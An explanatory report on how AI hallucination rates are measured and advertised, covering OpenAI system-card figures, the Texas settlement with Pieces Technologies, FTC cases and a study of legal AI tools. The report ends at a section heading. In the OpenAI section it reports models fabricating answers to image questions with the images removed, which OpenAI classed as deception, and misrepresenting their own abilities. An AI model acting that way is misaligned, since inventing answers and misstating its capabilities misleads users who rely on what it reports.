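The two error rates for gpt-5-thinking are similar, but one is the share of claims that are wrong and the other is the share of responses with a major error. The average response has 7.2 correct claims, and 4.5% of all claims are wrong, which works out to about 0.34 wrong claims per response. Up to a third of responses could therefore contain at least one error, depending on how many errors fall in the same response. Of these responses, OpenAI published only the share with a major error, and it does not define "major" in its section on hallucinations.

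OpenAI dropped the distinction in its launch post, writing that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and about 80% less likely than o3's when GPT-5 was thinking. These numbers match the system card's figures for major errors, 44% and 78%, rounded up, but OpenAI left out the word "major".

Software built on OpenAI's models often runs without web search, so OpenAI also tested what the models could do from memory. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% wrongly. gpt-5-main answered 47% wrongly, slightly more than the 46% it got right. Their predecessors, o3 and GPT-4o, did only a little worse, answering 46% and 52% wrongly. OpenAI also asked for long answers about people, objects and concepts, using the public question sets LongFact and FActScore. On those, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors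 as o3, both with and without search.

So OpenAI could have advertised a hallucination rate of either 4.5% or 40% for the same model. The 4.5% is a share of claims, the 40% is a share of questions, and the prompts differ, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from web search. Outsiders can nearly repeat the LongFact and FActScore tests, because the questions and OpenAI's instructions to the grader are public, but they can't repeat the test on ordinary requests.

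### Harder prompts and relative results

OpenAI used the same kind of test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The company's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. With web search, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and tax, and current events.

Such a rate can exclude some classes of hallucination. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and counted how often the model answered anyway. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. With a looser format, the figures were 54% and 34.1%. OpenAI listed these results under deception, so a buyer who read only the section on hallucinations would have missed them.

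In April 2026, OpenAI changed its hallucination test for GPT-5.5, using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It wrote that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, and that its responses contained an error 3% less often. The first figure probably means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. A literal 23% increase in the share of correct claims would bring it above 100% if more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct.

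The two improvements differ so much because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. Suppose the older model made 10 claims per response, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 65% of its responses would contain an error. If the new model got 7.7% of its claims wrong but made 12 or 13 per response, about 63% of its responses would still contain an error. A company's staff would have to correct almost as many responses as before.

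OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on representative ChatGPT prompts as part of its checks for deception. Fabricated facts appeared more often than with GPT-5.4. The company suspected that its method of removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms, and said it would investigate.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT, reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. The announcement gives no absolute rates, so the 52.5% reduction could be from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a hospital.

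OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the three sets of prompts behind these claims: ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI chose all three to be hard and warns that the results don't reflect how often the model makes errors in production. It also counted responses with any factual error, whereas the GPT-5 figure of 4.8% counted only those with major errors, so the two response rates aren't comparable.

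Hard prompts let researchers compare models using fewer responses, because models make more errors on them. A developer needs roughly 4,700 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but only about 200 to detect a fall from 20% to 10%. However, buyers can't learn from error rates on hard prompts how often a model will make errors in ordinary use.

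### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI used flagged conversations again for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The only test in the hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses them. The company removes identifying details from the conversations, runs the new model on them and measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the specific error that the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models did little reasoning. OpenAI shows the rates only in a chart and doesn't give the number of conversations.

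Error rates on such a set are high by design, because it contains only conversations in which an earlier model made an error. OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as production rates, and no one can convert them into production rates without more information. Suppose a model makes an error in 40% of flagged conversations, and conversations of that kind make up 2% of all traffic. They add 0.8 percentage points to the production error rate. The other 98% of traffic might add almost nothing or ten points, but the test doesn't cover it. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the set leaves out falsehoods that sound right to everyone.

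Comparisons between models on this set can mislead too. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 10% of all conversations, but only half of their failures are the same. If the test contains only the conversations where the old model failed, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on half. The new model appears to fail half as often, although the two fail equally often in ordinary use.

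The real bias is probably smaller, because a model that failed once may succeed when it tries again, and the flags may come from users of several older models. OpenAI doesn't report which models the flags came from, so outsiders can't estimate how much of Astra's lead over Sol comes from this bias. A fairer comparison would add conversations that the new model's users flagged, but those exist only after its release.

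### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a result for an "internal hallucination benchmark" that changed twice within about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes for *Fortune* by comparing archived copies of the page.

| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
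|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI had published the page shortly after 2 p.m. and then withdrawn it. The company first blamed a bug in its publishing software and then an internet outage. Later it told Forlini that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. When the page became widely available late that afternoon, it carried the lower rates. The original rates were back by the following evening and also appear in a Dutch version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

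The temporary revised figures made Astra look better against its predecessor, because Sol's rate was 4.7 times Astra's, up from 2.9 times in the original version. Yet Sol's rate fell by 2.8 percentage points and Astra's by only 2.2. The similar drops suggest a common cause. Changing the grader so that it no longer wrongly flagged two or three sound answers in every hundred would lower both rates by about this much, but a change in the models' settings might do the same.

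An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Noise of a few points is a reasonable explanation for a score moving from 83% to 81%, but it is about as large as a rate of 4.2%, so OpenAI should have published an interval for that rate. The explanation also does not cover which of these things changed, or why the company then changed the figures back.

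Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked for the method in the system card and found "barely any details about the evaluation". They complained that OpenAI hadn't even given the number of test items. That number would have largely settled whether the change was due to chance. The 95% Wilson interval around 4.2% is 2.8% to 6.3% with 500 items and 3.7% to 4.8% with 5,000. If the 4.2% and the 2% came from independent runs, chance could plausibly explain the difference on a test of fewer than about 475 items, but not on a much larger one.

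Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They pointed out that this is quick to do and helps with marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said that scores often move in the last hours before a launch because the model version, its settings, the harness and the grading are still changing. He wanted companies to report what changed whenever they revise a figure.

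Chen's account fits a figure that changes between draft and publication better than it fits this case, because OpenAI had already published the 4.2% and later returned to it. But that return also counts against the harshest reading, that OpenAI wanted only the lowest number, because it would then have kept the 2%.

The other revisions did not all favor OpenAI. OpenAI temporarily lowered a mathematics score for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its rival Anthropic, from 87.8% to 78%, but it also raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test. Sol's score on a test of hacking ability rose from 5.5% to 11.5% and later went back to 5.5%. OpenAI explained in a footnote to the Dutch version of the page that the lower score came from a limit of 300 turns, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. None of the page's 17 footnotes is about the hallucination benchmark.

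### What the 4.2% counted

The benchmark may not test knowledge of the world. OpenAI listed it in a table of results on alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities. OpenAI also wrote that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. OpenAI does not confirm that the table and the text refer to the same test, but they may well do so, since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%. If so, the 4.2% covers statements such as a false claim to have access to a tool, and has little to do with wrong dates or invented court cases.

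Anthropic draws such distinctions more explicitly. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reports factual hallucinations separately from input hallucinations. It also tests whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in. OpenAI's test with missing images checks for a related weakness, but the company classifies it as deception. "Hallucination" may therefore cover different failures in different developers' system cards, and a buyer can't use the two companies' own cards to rank their models.

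It is also unclear which reasoning setting produced the 4.2% rate. According to a note on the launch page, scores are "the maximum at any effort", which means that OpenAI ran tests at several levels of reasoning and published the best result. For a hallucination rate, the best result is presumably the lowest, so 4.2% would be a best case and might not apply at other settings. But in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, to reflect the vast majority of usage, and reserved maximum effort for capability tests. A hallucination benchmark in a table on alignment could fall under either rule.

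### What a harness can do

The software around a model, called a harness, can change its score by far more than the two points at issue here. The clearest example from the same launch is ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out how to play unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra with two harnesses, as the technology news site TNW describes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

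The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it decide which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness and maximum reasoning. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and the run cost $18,817 instead of $26,098. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness.

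Astra's scores of 99.9% in OpenAI's harness and 62.7% in the standard harness are both genuine. Any software developer can use the features in OpenAI's harness, and customers who do have good reason to care about the higher score. But OpenAI's comparison was uneven, because it set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. Astra's 62.7% in that same harness is still a huge improvement. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote, but many news reports, including TNW's own, repeated the comparison without mentioning it.

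Nobody has published a similar pair of results for Astra's hallucination benchmark, so the size of the effect there is unknown. A harness that provides web search or keeps earlier documents in the model's context could plausibly prevent many errors. TNW also reports that Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, but that test uses different questions and a different denominator, so it can't confirm or refute the 4.2%.

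### A correction with a date

OpenAI handled another error in Astra's results more openly. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of tests that grade answers to health questions. OpenAI attributed the error to a misconfiguration and recorded the correction in the system card's change log. Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, the version for doctors and other clinicians, changed from the 63.4 given on the launch page to 64.7.

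OpenAI also published enough detail for readers to check how it adjusts these scores for length. Longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment. The deduction is therefore 1,185 / 500 × 1.47, or about 3.5 points, which gives an adjusted score of 64.7.

The log still leaves out the old scores and the setting that was wrong. Readers also cannot convert a HealthBench score into a hallucination rate, because graders give credit for other qualities of an answer too. But anyone who had relied on the earlier score could find out that it had changed, when, and broadly why. By contrast, readers who saw the 2% hallucination rate on launch day had to rely on archived pages and a reporter.

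### The minimum disclosure

To interpret the change in Astra's hallucination rate, a reader would have needed:

- the definition of a hallucination, and whether the percentage refers to claims, responses or questions
- the number of test items and the number of errors by each model, before and after the change
- the model version, reasoning effort, tools and harness in each run
- the grader and scoring rule, and whether either had changed
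- the dates of both revisions and the reason for each.

OpenAI could disclose all of this in a footnote without publishing its test questions or its users' conversations. An invented footnote might read: "Figures are the share of 2,000 responses that contained a false claim about the model's own abilities, without web search and with the same grader throughout. On 3 September we replaced results at low reasoning effort (Astra 84 errors, Sol 244) with results at high effort (40 and 188). On 4 September we restored the first set because most customers use low effort."

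From such a note, a reader could work out that the fall from 4.2% to 2% was too large to be chance and that it came from the reasoning setting. They could also work out which figure applied to their own use, but they would still have to trust OpenAI's counts.

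## Pieces Technologies and the claim of fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area healthcare AI company, advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000. It settled in September 2024 with the Texas attorney general, who alleged that the figure was probably wrong. Neither side has published the evidence that would show who was right.

### What the hospitals bought

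The company's software reads a patient's electronic record and writes a short running summary for hospital staff. At Children's Health, a paediatric hospital group in North Texas, the summary is about 100 words long, according to Hospital Management. Doctors, nurses and case managers use the summaries to hand patients over between shifts and plan their discharge. If a summary mentions a drug the patient never took, several people may read the mistake before anyone reopens the record.

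In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. The headline gave the same rate as a fraction, "<.001". Three months later the company was advertising a rate "under 0.001%", a hundred times lower, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems*.

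The software may have improved that much. Ruben Amarasingham, the chief executive, had said in August that the error rate was falling rapidly and would soon be below one in a million summaries. The earlier figure may also have been a cautious upper limit. But copying ".001" from the old headline and adding a percent sign would have given the same result, though there is no evidence that anyone did this. A count of errors beside each figure would have ruled out that mistake.

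By the time of the settlement, Pieces was advertising a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and fewer than 1 per 100,000 for "severe" ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two figures are the same, since 1/100,000 is 0.001%, but a hospital could easily have taken them for two separate findings, or for a stricter and a looser standard.

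### How the company measured it

The August announcement doesn't define "severe" or give the number of summaries checked. The advertised "1 per 100,000" has no unit, but Amarasingham's target in the announcement, one error in a million summaries, suggests that the company counted errors per summary. By September 2024 the software had written 5.4 million summaries, so a rate of one in 100,000 summaries would mean up to 54 severe errors. If the rate referred to individual statements, and each summary contained ten, it would allow about 540.

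Pieces Technologies' *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023) describes the rate as "observed" and audited through SafeRead, the company's own programme. The company credited its low rate partly to "adversarial AI", software that looks for faults in another system's output, and partly to human supervision. The rate therefore seems to describe summaries that had already passed these checks, which is reasonable because those are the summaries doctors see. But a hospital would need to know whether people had read a random sample of them or only the ones the software flagged.

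The company also guaranteed its rate by contract, which in principle gives a hospital a remedy that doesn't depend on any regulator. But the hospital would have to prove that the rate was too high, and it knows only about the errors its own staff notice. The chief medical officer of Houston Methodist Sugar Land, which uses the software, cited the low percentage of summaries that clinicians edited. A low edit rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because a busy doctor who trusts a summary has no reason to compare it with the record, and one who spots a mistake may not bother to correct it.

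### How many summaries someone has to read

Suppose reviewers read *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the reviewers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small *p* gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, it requires about 300,000 summaries without a single severe error.

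If the reviewers do find errors, they need a larger sample. For *k* errors, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the condition

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ/*k*!) = 0.05, where λ = *np*.

λ is 4.74 for one error and 6.30 for two. Reviewers also miss errors, and if they catch only half of the severe ones, they must read twice as many summaries to support the same claim.

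| Severe errors found | Summaries needed if reviewers catch every error | Summaries needed if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 599,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 949,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 1,259,000 |

Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each, which is quick for comparing a text with a hospital record, would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Amarasingham's target of one in a million would require three million clean summaries, but the company had produced only about a million when he announced that target.

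Even these numbers are too low, because errors in summaries of the same patient tend to cluster. If Monday's summary contains a false allergy, Tuesday's may well repeat it. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or 14 summaries each. Reviewers could avoid the problem by reading one summary per patient, but they would need 300,000 patients. At 14 summaries each, the two million summaries the company had written by November 2023 covered only about 144,000 patients.

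Reviewers could support such a claim with a few thousand readings instead of 300,000 by testing the drafts and the checks separately. If at most one draft in 1,000 contains a severe error, and the checks miss at most one in 100 of those errors, then the finished summaries contain at most one severe error in 100,000. Reviewers could support the first figure by reading 3,000 random drafts and finding no severe errors. They could support the second by planting 300 severe errors in other drafts and confirming that the checks catch them all. This method would suit a company that already combines AI checks with human ones.

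The weakness is that the planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A model's own mistakes tend to be plausible, and a second AI system may misread the same ambiguous note that the first one misread. Each of the two limits also has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the combined claim is guaranteed only 90% confidence.

A hospital could expose a badly wrong claim much more easily than it could confirm a correct one. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 summaries would have a 95% chance of containing at least one severe error. If the advertised rate were right, that chance would be only 0.3%, so a single severe error in the sample would be strong evidence against it. A true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times the advertised rate, would be harder to catch. The hospital would need about 30,000 summaries to have an 80% chance of finding two severe errors, the smallest number that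 would cast serious doubt on the claim in a sample that large.

Studies of clinical summaries are usually far smaller than this. Stanford University (2026) reported physicians' feedback on 100 AI-drafted hospital summaries, with hallucinations in 2% and no severe harm. If none of 100 summaries contains a severe error, the rule of three supports only the claim that the rate is below 3%. The physicians also reported omissions in 25% of the summaries. The only summary that a physician thought likely to cause moderate harm omitted that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics, although independent reviewers later judged that it posed no risk. A hallucination rate normally excludes omissions, so even a true rate of 1 in 100,000 wouldn't make a summary safe to rely on.

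### The allegation and the settlement

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the agreement in a press release on 18 September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data in real time. His office had investigated and concluded that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. It did not publish its own error rate.

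Paxton relied on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law. The act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but this agreement imposed none. The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company promises to behave in a certain way without admitting that it broke the law. Under the act, breaking such a promise counts as initial evidence of a violation, which the company must then rebut.

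The agreement gives Pieces these duties:

- If its marketing uses a metric to describe the output of its AI products, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, it may hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings.
- It must not make false, misleading or unsupported claims about its products, including their accuracy and how it tests and monitors them. It must also disclose any financial ties to people who endorse them.
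- It must warn current and future customers about harmful uses or misuses that it knows of or could reasonably discover.
- It must give customers documents that describe the data and models behind each product, its intended use, the training that staff need, its limitations and the risks to patients. The documents must also help customers watch for patterns of inaccurate output.
- It must show the attorney general that it is complying, if he asks.

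The first duty would have cleared up much of the confusion over "critical" and "severe". A hospital still couldn't have judged whether to believe the number, because the company need not disclose how many summaries reviewers read or how many errors they found, unless it considers these part of its method. The auditor would help more, but hiring one is optional. The duty also applies only to metrics the company advertises, so the company can comply by advertising none.

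The promises last five years, although the attorney general can release the company after one. They also bind any successor, which became relevant in September 2025, when the Dallas company Smarter Technologies bought Pieces and used its technology in a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

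### The company's denial

Pieces denied wrongdoing, said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, and accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) describes the company's objections in detail.

The company argued that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and that there was no evidence of any risk to the public. The press release did go further than the agreement, accusing the company of putting the public interest at risk without describing any patient who had been harmed. But the agreement requires the company to warn hospitals about risks to patients, so it covers more than the wording of advertisements.

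Pieces also argued that the dispute concerned only how it reported rates on its own severity scale. The industry has no standard scale for hallucinations in hospital summaries, and the company had spent years building one. This is a fair defence against the suggestion that it ignored an accepted method. A severity scale is also sensible, because a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong room number. But when a company invents its own scale, buyers can't know what "severe" means unless the company tells them, so the lack of a standard strengthens the case for disclosure.

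The company also said that it had paid no penalty and had signed the settlement to show leadership and work with the state on regulation. Companies often settle to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, so the signature doesn't show that the figure was wrong. No court found it false, and no one published a corrected rate. The attorney general called the figure "likely inaccurate" and the company denied this, but both are interested parties, and outsiders haven't seen the data.

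### How far consumer law reaches

Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* describes the case as the first settlement of its kind by a state attorney general. Texas used an existing consumer law rather than a new AI law, even though only hospitals buy the product. So in principle, officials can already challenge any specific error rate that a developer uses to sell a product.

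The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The agency can therefore win a case without finding out a product's true error rate, by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence for the rate it advertised. The evidence required depends on, among other things, the kind of claim, the harm if it is false and the cost of testing it. A developer who advertised fewer than one severe error in 100,000 after reading 5,000 summaries would be vulnerable under this rule even if the figure later turned out to be right.

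The FTC's 2025 case against Workado concerned a similar claim. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found it to be 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. According to the complaint, the underlying model worked well only on academic writing, although Workado had told customers that it covered a wide range of material. The tool may therefore have done well on texts like those used to develop it but badly on customers' texts.

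Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The company may not advertise the accuracy of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence, notify customers about the case and send compliance reports to the FTC.

Workado's claim was much easier to test than Pieces's. Anyone could paste text whose author they knew into the detector and check the result. On 50 texts, a tool with 98% accuracy would make about one mistake and a tool with 53% accuracy about 23. To test hospital summaries, an outsider would need patients' records, the hospital's cooperation and clinicians to read them.

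In other cases the FTC has relied on existing outside tests or on a company's failure to test at all. In 2024 it challenged IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software that claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC noted that the company's algorithms were not among the top 100 in NIST's tests. The same year it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", because the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

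Officials choose whether to bring these cases, and their priorities change. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. The order concerned a tool for generating fake reviews rather than an accuracy claim, but its cancellation shows that even a final order may not last.

Enforcement can also discourage companies from publishing numbers. Courts generally treat vague praise as harmless exaggeration, so "an extremely low rate of serious errors" is legally safer than a percentage. Even before the settlement, Pieces Technologies' marketing document *Empowering Clinicians and Driving Clinical Workflows with Pieces Inpatient Platform* (2024) gave no hallucination rate for the software's summaries, though it reported that the software made 70,388 predictions of when patients would go home,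 compared with 25,743 by the hospital's manual process.

### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to publish an accuracy figure. Under Article 15, the instructions for a high-risk AI system must declare its level of accuracy and the metrics used. Article 13 also requires them to describe the accuracy users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants, grade exams or assess people's credit, as well as AI in certain products that already need safety approval.

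None of this applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Once they apply, a developer who breaks them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

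Developers must also keep dated and signed test reports, which authorities can demand to see but buyers cannot. This goes further than the Texas agreement, because an official could compare the declared rate with the count of errors behind it. For most of the listed uses, developers assess their own compliance. The Act does not prescribe a metric, but it asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, one developer could declare errors per statement and another severe errors per document.

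The Act also leaves out many of the products whose error rates people most want to know. A tool that summarises hospital records may fall outside the high-risk category if it only drafts notes and doesn't count as a medical device. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it about their health or legal problems, so Article 15 doesn't oblige OpenAI to declare how often ChatGPT answers such questions incorrectly.

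## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Pieces Technologies advertised a very low rate of severe errors. Some companies that sell AI tools to lawyers went further and advertised no hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three tools from two of these companies in spring 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. The companies disputed the results, partly because they and the researchers meant different things by "hallucination".

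### What the companies promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, run the databases in which most US lawyers look up cases and statutes. In late 2023 both began selling AI tools that answer legal questions in prose and cite sources. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a legal database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. A model given the relevant cases is less likely to invent one.

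Casetext, a smaller company, made the boldest claim about its tool CoCounsel, which combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with a legal database. In *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys*, the company wrote that it had instructed the software to answer from passages in its databases or not at all, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". It described more than 4,000 hours of work on about 30,000 legal questions but gave no error rate. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in August 2023 for $650 million.

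Thomson Reuters said its Westlaw tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Mike Dahn, who heads Westlaw product management, said on a podcast that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) gives the rest of the remark, in which he said the company didn't often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". A tool that rarely invents cases or statutes could still misstate the law.

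LexisNexis worded its promise more carefully. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" but added that no generative AI tool could be 100% accurate. The promise covers only citations that link to a document in the company's database. Jeff Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, said that a citation appears without a link when LexisNexis cannot validate it. The promise is close to true by definition, because a link can only lead to a document that exists. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also meet this standard.

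LexisNexis later removed "hallucination-free" from the article. In the newer version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, the company promises that linked citations are "verified and reliable". That is arguably a bigger promise, since a lawyer could reasonably expect a reliable citation to support the answer.

### A real case cited for a law it struck down

In one of the study's examples, Lexis+ AI stated that a new Missouri law makes it a misdemeanour to sleep or camp on state-owned land without permission. It cited *Byrd v. State*, a real 2023 Missouri Supreme Court decision, but didn't mention that the court struck down the law in that decision. A lawyer who relied on the answer might tell a client to expect prosecution under an invalid law.

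If the citation was linked, LexisNexis kept its promise, because the link leads to a real case. Someone who counts only invented cases would also record no hallucination, but Magesh and colleagues record one because the answer misstates the law.

Dahn later came close to accepting the researchers' view of the word "hallucination". In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), he preferred the word "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications, and customers care at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether a source supports the claim under the relevant jurisdiction and date, not just whether it exists.

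They still disagree about how dangerous this kind of mistake is. Magesh and colleagues consider a misused real case potentially worse than an invented one because it is harder to spot. A quick search exposes an invented case, but someone has to read *Byrd* to find this mistake. Dahn replies that lawyers must read the cases they cite anyway and will usually notice the mistake when they do. He concedes that reading the cited sources doesn't always expose an answer that is entirely wrong. Lawyers also buy these tools largely to save reading, so the tools are less valuable if lawyers must still read every case they cite.

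### How the researchers tested the tools

Magesh and colleagues preregistered 202 questions on 22 March 2024, before testing the tools on them:

- 80 general research questions, including practice questions for the bar exam and requests to explain well-known rules
- 70 questions whose answers depend on place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree
- 22 questions with a false premise, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
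- 30 questions of simple fact, such as the year of a decision.

The researchers pasted each question by hand into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, they put the questions to GPT-4 without access to any documents. They instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it abstain less often and so raised its hallucination rate.

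Legally trained coders first judged whether each response was correct, incorrect or a refusal. Any false statement made a response incorrect, even if the statement didn't affect the answer, while a partial answer without false statements counted as correct. For correct responses, the coders then checked the citations. They called a response grounded if its sources supported its main claims, ungrounded if it gave no source for a main claim, and misgrounded if it cited a source that didn't support the claim. For example, a correct statement about same-sex marriage would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

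The study's headline categories combine these labels. A response counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, incomplete if it is a refusal or is ungrounded, and accurate if it is both correct and grounded.

One of three coders judged each response. A fourth, who had seen only the written rules, then judged a random sample of 48 and agreed with the original label on 41 of them (85.4%). Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

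kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between coders, corrected for chance, was 0.77, which implies that they would have agreed on about 37% of responses by chance. They disagreed on one response in seven, which could shift a tool's hallucination rate by several percentage points but is unlikely to have turned a rate near zero into 17%.

### The results

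| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 131 (65%) | 85 (42%) | 40 (20%) | 98 (49%) |
| Incomplete | 37 (18%) | 51 (25%) | 128 (63%) | 17 (8%) |
| Hallucinated | 34 (17%) | 66 (33%) | 34 (17%) | 87 (43%) |
| Hallucinated, as a share of responses that were not incomplete | 21% | 44% | 46% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so rarely gave a complete answer. When it did, it was wrong or miscited its sources nearly half the time, about as often as GPT-4.

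The 95% Wilson interval for hallucinations is 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 39% for Westlaw's tool, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Length explains some of it, because a single false statement was enough to count against a response, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words while Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If every word carried the same risk, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate on the last measure from 21% to about 31%, which is less than half the distance to Westlaw's 44%.

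The tools also failed in different ways. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations. In these cases, the tool often retrieved useful documents but misread them. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was a poor search, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinations.

### Testing the wrong product

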